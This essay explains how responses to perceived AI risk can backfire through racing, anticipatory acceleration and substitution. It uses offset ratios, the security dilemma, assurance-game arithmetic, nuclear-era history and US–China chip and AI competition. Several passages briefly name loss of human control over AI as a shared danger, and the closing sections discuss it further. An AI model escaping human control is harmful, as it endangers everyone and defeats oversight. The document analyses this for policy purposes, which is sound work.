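# How responses to perceived AI risk can increase the risk

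## What it means for a response to increase risk

Many of the people who build, fund and regulate artificial intelligence believe it could cause a catastrophe, and they act on that belief. Legislators write rules for AI companies, and governments try to get powerful AI before other governments do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon backed the call (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). Any of these responses may lower the risk, but it may also raise the risk, because other people see or anticipate it and change what they do.

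Most of the responses concern *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models. American lawmakers identify these companies by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under California's 2025 law, as the National Law Review summarises it, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). New York uses the same number, and both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with revenues above $500 million a year, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it through fine-tuning, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

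### Perceived risk and the two dangers

*Perceived risk* is how dangerous the people responding to AI believe it is, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly thinks a rival is close to a breakthrough will still hurry, and if it skips safety checks to save time, it can increase the actual risk.

People who call AI dangerous can mean two different things. *Shared danger* is harm that AI could do to everyone, whoever builds it; the usual example is loss of human control over AI. *Rival danger* is the harm a state or company expects if a competitor gets powerful AI first. The builders of the first atomic bomb faced both kinds. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) recounts that the physicist Edward Teller calculated in 1942 that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. The calculation was flawed, but physicists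 kept worrying until the first test in 1945. The United States, which also feared that Nazi Germany was building its own bomb, went ahead with the test.

News that AI is more powerful than anyone thought can lead people to slow down or speed up. They have reason to slow down if they fear a disaster that would strike them along with everyone else, and reason to speed up if they fear a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a disaster would end both firms' profits, while a rival's progress cuts only one firm's. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high.

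*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some laboratory evidence. Competitive pressure increased unsafe development among participants, while a high personal risk reduced it. Because that risk was private, it only roughly represents a danger that everyone shares.

The difference matters because developers give too little weight to danger they share. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize when a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all of them hope to gain. In the model, each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. If one company slows down, the others slow down too, but by less.

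### Hazard and probability

To add up the effects of a response, it helps to have a measure of risk that can be added. *Hazard* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazard summed over a period is *cumulative hazard*, written H, and the probability of a catastrophe during the period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. The formula comes from asking how likely the world is to get through unharmed. Cut the period into n short steps, each with hazard H/n. The chance of surviving one step is 1 − H/n, and the chance of surviving them all is (1 − H/n)^n, which approaches e^(−H) as the steps get shorter. Whatever remains is the probability of catastrophe.

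In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, which adds up to an H of 0.12 and a probability, P, of about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because the later months matter only if the world has survived the earlier ones. H and P are nearly equal at small values but differ substantially at large ones. For example, a 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to an H of 1.386.

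Hazards from different sources can be added directly, but adding their probabilities overstates the total risk. For example, if two groups of developers each carry a cumulative hazard of 0.10, each group has a 9.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding those probabilities gives 19.0 percent, but their combined hazard of 0.20 converts to a probability of 18.1 percent.

### Direct effect, offset and backfire

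Suppose careful developers contribute a cumulative hazard of 0.10 over some period, and everyone else contributes another 0.10. A legislature then passes a rule that binds the careful developers and lowers their hazard to 0.04. The *direct effect* of a response is the reduction in risk it produces where it applies, before anyone else adjusts. In this example, it is 0.06.

When others adjust to the rule, some of the work moves to developers outside it, and the hazard there rises from 0.10 to 0.13. This increase of 0.03 is the *offset*. The *offset ratio* is the offset divided by the direct effect. Here it is 0.5, so the adjustments undo half of what the rule achieved. Total hazard still falls from 0.20 to 0.17, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 18.1 to 15.6 percent.

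*Backfire* means an offset ratio above one. In this example, the rule backfires if hazard elsewhere rises above 0.16, because the world is then in more danger than it would be without the rule.

| Case | Careful developers | Elsewhere | Total H | Offset ratio | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | none | 18.1% |
| Rule; others also grow more careful | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.33 | 11.3% |
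| Rule; nobody else adjusts | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0 | 13.1% |
| Rule; partial offset | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 15.6% |
| Rule; break-even | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1 | 18.1% |
| Rule; backfire | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 1.33 | 19.7% |

In general, if D is the direct effect and r the offset ratio, a response lowers cumulative hazard H by D × (1 − r). The ratio should be calculated from hazards, because percentage points distort it when risk is high. For example, if the probability of catastrophe P starts at 75 percent and a response removes a hazard of 1.0 but adds back 0.5, the offset ratio is 0.5. In percentage points, P first falls by 43 and then rises by 27, which gives a ratio of more than 0.6. The choice of measure doesn't affect whether a response backfires, because P always rises when H does.

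The effect of a response should be measured against what would have happened without it, not against conditions beforehand. If hazard outside the rule would have climbed from 0.10 to 0.13 anyway, for example because computers got cheaper, then the offset is zero and the rule deserves full credit. A before-and-after comparison can also miss a real offset, because hazard elsewhere may look flat only because the rule stopped it from falling. Nobody observes the world without the response, so every offset ratio depends on an estimate of that world.

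Climate economists have long estimated a ratio of the same form. The United Nations' panel on climate science, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) pools 25 modelling studies, in which leakage ranges from −8.25 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27.27 percent. A negative figure means that emissions also fell outside the scheme, which can happen when cleaner technology spreads. Estimated leakage was lower when schemes covered more of the world's emissions. In one study the paper cites, leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joined the European Union's effort.

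Leakage above 100 percent would be backfire, and one model that the IPCC reviewed gave a range of 25 to 130 percent, depending on its assumptions. The panel thought backfire unlikely. It would require most of the savings to come from factories moving abroad, and governments usually exempt or protect the industries that could move. These figures don't carry over to AI, but the assumptions that raised the high estimates included increasing returns to scale and strategic behaviour among producers. AI development plausibly has both, which is a reason for AI forecasters to be concerned.

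The term "backfire" comes from energy economics. A more efficient car makes driving cheaper, so people drive more and burn some of the fuel they would have saved. Economists call this rebound. If the extra driving uses up a fifth of the expected saving, the rebound is 20 percent. If total energy use ends up higher than it would have been without the improvement, they call it backfire. In *The Rebound Effect*, a review of more than 500 studies and reports, Sorrell (2007) concluded that economy-wide rebound is at least 10 percent and often higher, but that the evidence does not show that backfire is routine. Sorrell considered backfire most likely for technologies with very wide uses, such as the steam engine and the electric motor.

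### How the added risk arises

Other people's adjustments can add risk in three main ways. In *racing*, states or companies develop AI faster and less carefully because they fear what a competitor will do with it. In *anticipatory acceleration*, developers hurry to finish something because they expect it to be banned or made more expensive. In *substitution*, work moves from a restricted activity, product or developer to an unrestricted one. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes firms that shift functions across organisations or borders, or replace a regulated practice with a less visible one.

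Anticipatory acceleration can leave the offset ratio undefined. Developers may speed up their work before an expected rule takes effect, and the legislature may then fail to pass it. The direct effect is then zero, so the ratio would require dividing by zero, and the added hazard is the whole effect.

### Two meanings of overreaction

Critics of AI regulation often call it an overreaction, which can mean either that it costs more than it is worth or that it raises the risk it was meant to lower. An example in Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* shows the difference. One country cuts its emissions by 100 tons, and emissions in another rise by 95. The offset ratio is 0.95, so the policy has not backfired. Total emissions still fall by 5 tons, but few policymakers would want to pay for so small a reduction.

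A response can also sacrifice too much to be worthwhile even when nothing offsets the risk reduction, as when a ban removes a little risk but delays many useful medicines. A response that sacrifices little can still backfire. These two objections require different evidence. Judging whether a response is worthwhile requires valuing what it sacrifices, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about that. Whether it backfires depends on what other people do because of it.

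### Risk compensation and moral hazard

Two older ideas resemble backfire but differ from it. One is *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. The idea is best known from a 1975 study in which the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers of safer cars drove more dangerously, so American safety standards did not improve overall safety. This is an offset ratio of about one. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, notes that later work found errors in Peltzman's results.

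Newer experiments find smaller effects. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) describes how experimenters, who sometimes wore a mask, asked more than 4,500 pedestrians in Paris for directions. Pedestrians came between 1 and 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore one. The researchers then modelled infection with deliberately extreme values, assuming that a mask only halves the risk and that people come 15 centimetres closer because of it. Even then, risk compensation never cancelled the mask's protection, so the offset ratio stayed below one.

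Risk compensation is a behaviour, and backfire is one possible result of it. Risk compensation starts from a belief that the danger has gone down, as when a driver takes more chances in a safer car. By contrast, a state that races, or a developer that hurries to beat a rule, is usually reacting to someone's belief that the danger is high. Risk compensation is still relevant to AI policy, since a method that makes a model safer may tempt its developer to release it sooner, but it explains only some of the ways caution can backfire.

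*Moral hazard* means taking more risk because somebody else will bear the harm. Writers sometimes use it as another name for risk compensation, as *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* does in passing. Stafford and colleagues distinguish the two by cause. Risk compensation occurs when a given action becomes less likely to do harm, whereas moral hazard occurs when the harm shifts from the person who decides to someone else. For example, a government would create moral hazard if it promised to pay for any damage AI companies caused, even though the promise would not make their models safer.

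## The security dilemma and the spiral of fear

Political scientists studied arms races long before AI became a concern. Their central idea is the *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe. John Herz named it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live alongside one another under no common authority. Each group fears attack and gathers power for defence. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to fear them. A *spiral* occurs when states repeatedly arm in response to one another out of fear rather than a wish to attack.

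The historian Herbert Butterfield observed in 1951 that people feel their own fear vividly but find it hard to believe that anyone could be afraid of them. A government that knows it means no harm therefore tends to read a rival's arming as proof of hostility. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example from the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the alliance, just as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO was evidence that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

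### The premises

One condition of the security dilemma is that neither side wants to attack. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase a rabbit instead, and voicing that distrust makes the others more likely to do the same.

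The security dilemma also requires that neither side can prove its good intentions. No court can hold a state to its promises, and even a sincere government cannot bind its successors.

Finally, defensive steps must look offensive. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid Germany's coast and cut off its trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw it as directed against them. Jervis thinks they were right about that but overlooked how much their own navy threatened Germany.

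### Offence, defence and telling them apart

According to Jervis, two conditions determine how severe the dilemma is. One is the *offence-defence balance*, which is whether territory is easier to take or to hold. Suppose one state adds ten units of arms. If defence has the advantage, a rival might need only five to restore its security. The first state then adds two and a half, and the buildup levels off at about 20 units in all. If offence has the advantage, the rival might need twelve units to offset the ten, the first state then needs more than fourteen, and the buildup continues with no natural limit. An advantage for offence also rewards whoever strikes first, so it is dangerous for a frightened state to wait for clear evidence.

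The other condition is whether states can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. A line of forts cannot invade anybody. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours did, which made supply harder for any attacker, including Russia. Where measures like these are enough, peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone, and a state that buys heavy tanks and mobile artillery gives others warning. Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds:

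| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel secure |
| **Postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and others get warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis finds that for most of history, defence has had the advantage but states could not tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. He finds that Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous case, in which attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation still look alike. This was largely because leaders wrongly expected the attacker to win quickly. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood the weapons they already owned, they would have been in the doubly stable world, where defence has the advantage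 and can be told apart from offence. A false belief about the offence-defence balance can therefore start an arms race that the real balance would not have caused.

AI does badly on the second condition. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or an attacker exploit them, so a rival who sees only a large data centre learns little about its purpose. The offence-defence balance is harder to judge because it depends on capabilities that nobody has built yet.

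### An assurance game

Game theorists call the stag hunt an *assurance game* because each player will cooperate if sufficiently assured that the other will. Suppose two states must each choose whether to race to build powerful AI or hold back. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint will therefore both race if each thinks the other has only a 60 percent chance of holding back.

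The threshold depends on two differences between payoffs. One is what a state saves by racing if the other races, here 2 − 0 = 2. The other is what it gains by restraining if the other restrains, here 4 − 3 = 1. The required chance is the first difference divided by the sum of the two:

p* = 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3

A danger that both states share lowers this threshold, while danger from a rival raises it. Suppose racing risks losing control of AI, and this risk reduces each of a state's racing payoffs by 1. Racing alone is then worth 2 and racing together is worth 1, so the threshold falls to 1/3. If that risk is absent but falling behind would be disastrous, so that restraining alone is worth −3, the threshold rises to 5/6.

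| Case | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Chance of restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Shared danger, only from a state's own racing | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Shared danger, from anyone's racing | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Rival danger | 4 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 5/6 |
| Rival danger, and shared danger from a state's own racing | 4 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 2/3 |

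The 1/3 threshold depends on the generous assumption that a state avoids the shared danger by restraining alone. If a rival's AI could escape control and harm everyone, a state that restrained alone would suffer too, and the threshold would fall only to 1/2. Shared danger encourages restraint only to the extent that a state's own restraint reduces that danger. In the last row, the two dangers cancel out, so a government that came to believe strongly in both would be no more willing to hold back than before.

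All of this assumes that each state prefers mutual restraint to winning alone. If racing alone were worth 5 in the basic game, the game would be a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which racing is better whatever the other state does, and trust would not help. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game, because winning could bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home. A government that discounts those dangers would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

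### How a false alarm becomes a spiral

States rarely know their rivals' preferences. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, survey models in which a "normal" state has the preferences of the assurance game and a "bad" state always chooses conflict. With the payoffs of the basic game above, two normal states will race if each sees more than a 1/3 chance that the other is bad. Even if every normal state would show restraint, the chance of meeting restraint would then be below the 2/3 needed to make restraint worthwhile.

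Mistakes about what a rival is doing can cause a race even between states that start with plenty of trust. Suppose that 10 percent of states always race, the rest hold back, and observers mistake holding back for racing 5 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 rivals, 100 race and are correctly seen as racing, while another 45 hold back but appear to race. The chance that a rival that appears to be racing is actually holding back is therefore 45 in 145, or 31 percent. A state that began 90 percent confident that its rival would hold back is now far below the 2/3 threshold, so it races. Its rival sees real racing, does not know about the false alarm, and concludes that it faces an aggressor.

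Nobody in this example is irrational. Andrew Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, made the same point against writers who blamed spirals on psychological bias. In Kydd's model of an arms race, it is rational for a state to become more afraid when its rival builds up arms, because aggressive states are more likely to do so.

Scholars disagree about how often this happens between states that only want security. In later work on trust, published in 2005, Kydd concluded that such tragic spirals are probably a small share of observed conflicts, especially as information improves. He therefore read the start of the Cold War as mainly a justified American response to a Soviet Union that might well have been expansionist. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that Kydd's conclusion about spirals comes from a model in which the states meet only once. When states meet repeatedly and neither can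 tell what the other has misperceived, tragic conflict can remain likely even as misperception becomes very rare. One reason may be that false alarms become more convincing as they become rarer. In the arithmetic above, if observers make the mistake only 1 percent of the time, the chance that an apparent racer is really holding back drops to 8 percent.

### The deterrence model

Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* contrasts the spiral model with the *deterrence model*, in which at least one state really wants to expand and holds back only while it expects firm resistance. Restraint by its opponent looks like weakness and invites aggression.

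The two models call for opposite policies. Threats make a frightened rival more dangerous, while reassurance calms it. An ambitious rival responds to reassurance with further demands, and credible threats restrain it. A government that misjudges its rival will therefore choose a policy that does harm. In the 1930s many British leaders believed that the First World War had been avoidable, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis judges that their policy was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but that with Hitler it helped destroy Europe. France's harder line against Germany in the 1920s may have created needless hostility.

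Whether the offset ratio is positive or negative can depend on which model fits the rival. If one state slows its AI development, a fearful rival might relax and slow down as well, which makes the offset negative and adds to the benefit. An ambitious rival might instead speed up to take the lead. The offset is then positive, and the slowdown could backfire if the rival is less careful.

A state can sometimes find out whether its rival is peaceful or aggressive. Kydd's 1997 model shows that a peaceful state can signal its intentions by refraining from a build-up, and that weak states and those for which arming is expensive or war would be very damaging are especially likely to do so. The signal has to carry some military risk, because an aggressor would also make a concession that was without risk, but a concession that gives away too much is too dangerous to make. Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement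 in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops was persuasive partly because an expansionist leader would have been unlikely to make it.

### The fear of a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The American effort became the Manhattan Project in 1942. It employed roughly 130,000 people at its height and cost about $2 billion.

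Germany was far behind. In 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists continued with a much smaller reactor programme. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb.

Fear drove the American race to build an atomic bomb before Germany, but the race was not a security dilemma, because Germany was an aggressor and the two countries had been at war since December 1941. The race also did not spiral, because the Germans knew too little about the American project to speed up in response.

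The assurance game still helps explain the American decision. If a Nazi monopoly on the bomb has a payoff of −20 and the other payoffs of the basic game stay the same, the United States would have needed to be 96 percent sure that Germany was holding back to justify holding back itself. Nobody could have been that sure in 1942, so the decision was reasonable on those payoffs, even though the belief behind it turned out to be wrong.

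The model explains what happened next less well. The fear of a German bomb had largely gone by the end of 1944, but the project continued, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, but almost all the other scientists stayed. By then the project had other purposes, above all the war against Japan. Correcting a false belief about a rival may therefore do little to stop a race once there are other reasons to continue it.

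### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. American intelligence agencies estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. The supposed missile gap became an issue in the 1960 presidential election, which John F. Kennedy won.

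In September 1961, after the first spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Later evidence put the number of operational missiles at about four. The forecast of 500 was based on what Soviet industry could build rather than what Soviet leaders had ordered, but American planners could not safely ignore it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made matters worse by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

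In a 1967 speech, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary since 1961, said that the United States had built its arsenal to guard against a possible Soviet build-up, and that with better information about Soviet plans it would not have needed so large a one. By then the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union also kept building, and had about 1,600, including some under construction, when the two countries froze their numbers in 1972.

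This case is much closer to a spiral than the German one. The United States overestimated the Soviet force, armed heavily as a precaution, and then faced a real build-up of the kind it had feared. It is harder to establish how much of the Soviet build-up was a reaction to the American one. It is also unclear whether both sides only wanted security, because Khrushchev was using the missile boasts to put pressure on the West over Berlin. American fear had domestic sources too. Air Force intelligence tended to give the highest estimates of the Soviet force, and the Air Force would operate most of the new American missiles.

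### Fear or conflicting interests

Many arms build-ups reflect real conflicts of interest. If two states want the same islands, each may understand the other perfectly and arm anyway, and from outside their behaviour looks just like a spiral of fear.

In *Racing toward Tragedy?*, Liff and Ikenberry (2014) tried to separate the two causes in Asia, where several countries were strengthening their forces as China's grew. Following Jervis, they asked whether offence or defence had the advantage and whether states could tell offensive measures from defensive ones. They also asked whether clashing interests drove the build-ups and whether each side understood the other's motives. They inferred a security dilemma where interests did not clash and motives were unclear.

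Australia was close to a pure case of the security dilemma. It had no territorial dispute with China, traded heavily with it, and was separated from it by a wide ocean. Even so, Australia's 2009 defence plan proposed the country's largest military build-up since the Second World War, including a doubling of its submarine fleet. Australian officials cited the pace of China's military growth and the secrecy around it. Singapore also had no territorial dispute with China and showed a milder form of the same pattern.

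Vietnam was at the other extreme. It ordered six submarines from Russia for $2 billion in 2009 and raised its defence budget by 70 percent in 2011. Liff and Ikenberry found little evidence that Vietnam did this because it misunderstood China's intentions. The two countries had a long and sometimes violent dispute over islands in the South China Sea, and Vietnam was arming to defend its claims.

The test has limits. The country studies rely heavily on official statements, which governments may shape to justify spending they already want. The studies also contain little direct evidence on the offence-defence balance. Liff and Ikenberry think China's future intentions are unknowable, so they cannot confirm the premise that both sides want only security. They can identify whether a neighbour has a concrete dispute with China, which is useful but leaves out motives such as prestige and the interests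 of arms makers. A build-up that begins for those reasons can still frighten others and start a spiral.

AI development has a similar mixture of causes, since companies would compete for customers even if no government feared another. Reassurance between governments can remove only the part of a race that comes from fear, and that part can be hard to isolate. Liff and Ikenberry found, for example, that Japan was arming both because it was unsure of China's intentions and because the two countries claimed the same islands in the East China Sea. Greater openness about China's military plans might have eased the uncertainty, but it would not have settled who owned the islands.

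## Whether United States–China AI competition is a spiral

Politicians and researchers often describe the United States and China as caught in an AI race that neither wants. This race is a spiral of fear only if both governments act mainly out of fear of each other, each sets its policy in response to the other's, and both would rather hold back together than win alone. Any of these conditions could be false. China might be building chips that it would have built anyway, or the United States might simply want to be ahead.

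### What each government says it fears

American officials mostly describe the danger posed by rivals. Vice President JD Vance warned a 2025 summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. A year later, officials and lawmakers still worried about surveillance, cyberattacks and military decision-making, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

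Fear of China is also useful to people with other reasons to oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects the submissions that AI companies sent to the White House in 2025. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and, in the same document, argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. OpenAI may have been sincere, but a statement like this is weak evidence of how much American policy comes from fear.

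Chinese officials say they fear containment. In a 2023 debate at the United Nations, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' development. Officials also mention the risk of losing control of AI. In April 2025, Xi Jinping spoke to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". At the White House with Donald Trump in September 2026, he said that AI must stay "always under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that this language lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party, so it too may be partly for show.

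The Chinese leadership also fears for its own rule. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the success of the chatbot, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made Beijing anxious about losing ground to the United States, and also about official ideology and the security of the regime. The government responded with rules on generative AI to protect stability at home, while also promoting China's own technology. The final rules, issued in July 2023, reflect the tension between these aims. Regulators dropped a draft plan to license all services in advance, but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and a duty to respect "core socialist values".

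Fear for the regime doesn't fit the security dilemma well. A chatbot that ignores censorship would trouble the Communist Party even if Washington had no hostile intentions toward China, and no American promise of restraint would make it harmless to the Party. This fear also gives Beijing a reason to slow some products down.

### Whether each side's policy follows the other's

According to Zeng, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American ones in January 2025, which caused anxiety in the United States and intensified the competition. By then, each country's progress had clearly alarmed the other.

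However, some of what looks like a reaction to a rival is domestic politics. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety in the same month that DeepSeek released its model, but the Republican Party had already promised the repeal in its 2024 platform.

Each side describes the other as the one escalating. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) quotes a source familiar with US–China trade talks who complained in July 2026 that China "has continued to escalate" with measures against American firms. Asia Times (2026) reports that, at about the same time, Chinese commentators predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI and that this would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

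### Chips

Chip controls are the best evidence that one side's policy changes the other's. Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to Abiri, Chinese companies stockpiled chips, used restricted ones through cloud services and sped up their own innovation. DeepSeek trained its model on H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The training reportedly cost $6 million, compared with the roughly $100 million American competitors had spent, though DeepSeek's total development cost was probably much higher than $6 million.

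The United States responded to the workarounds in November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, when the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, under licence, but that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own supply. If Bessent is right about the reason, China kept trying to replace American chips even after the United States eased part of the restriction that prompted the effort, and it has good reason not to depend again on a supplier it has already lost once.

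China's chip drive is only partly a reaction to US export controls. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2018 Xi told the Politburo to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. The controls probably sped up an existing policy, so only the extra speed counts as an offset to their effects.

The reaction also does not show that the controls failed. Bessent thinks China's chips are probably many years behind. Roytburg says that loosening the controls was one of Xi's main requests at the September summit. Xi would have little reason to ask for that if the controls were helping China overall.

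### General AI or applications

People in the American debate often assume that China is trying to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Chinese policy documents focus more on using AI across the economy. The official account of the April 2025 Politburo session called for AI work that is "strongly oriented toward applications". That August, the government's "AI Plus" plan set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

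Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is general AI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence. The Politburo session also called for China to master advanced chips and basic software, which both general AI and applications need. Outside observers therefore can't infer the goal from the spending. The best Chinese models may also not be public. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June 2026 that China might well have very strong unreleased models.

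American policy is ambiguous too. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Yet Katzke and Futerman wrote that December that most American politicians still wanted a general lead in technology, not superintelligence in particular. The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", so its use of the phrase is not evidence of its goals.

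If the Chinese government mainly wants AI applications, Americans who race to build superintelligence before China may be racing a rival that is not trying very hard to build it. The United States made a similar mistake in the Second World War, when it raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, whose own program was small. The evidence that China emphasizes applications is fairly good for government policy but much weaker for its leading AI companies.

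### The case for competing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". On this view, coming second to an authoritarian state is unacceptable, and an agreement that the state might break offers little protection.

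Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries. In a 2024 essay, he said he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI "to achieve robust military superiority". In a September 2026 essay, he called on AI companies to slow down but still warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the essay that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium.

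Supporters of competition also argue that a lead gives a country time to be cautious. A country two years ahead could spend a year on safety work and still be ahead. This explains how someone can ask American companies to slow down and ask Washington to hold China back without contradiction. But the argument depends on the leader actually using that time for safety, even though each month spent this way brings the rival closer.

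### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the same premises used to argue for it, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project could finish. They see only three ways the United States could avoid that danger. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely because it would need enormous data centres. China might think it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

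Katzke and Futerman describe two more dangers, which exist even without a war. The first is that developers lose control of the AI, which is most likely when it improves very fast. An advantage can be decisive only if AI improves that fast, because slower progress would let rivals keep up or interfere. The second is that, if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would hold decisive power over everyone else in the country, which might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

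One argument is that winning the race is so dangerous that the race is a trust dilemma, or assurance game, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. On this view, checks on compliance would not have to be perfect.

How imperfect the checks can be depends heavily on the numbers. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their case with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. The payoffs for racing alone and holding back alone appear to have been swapped in print; their argument requires 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. By the formula for the assurance game, a state should then hold back if it sees at least a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will do the same:

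p* = (1 − 0) / [(1 − 0) + (10 − 2)] = 1/9

Another example in the same paper is far less reassuring. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance China will build it, an outcome it considers as bad as the disaster. It therefore builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. If building carried a 40 percent risk instead, anything above 60 percent would be enough.

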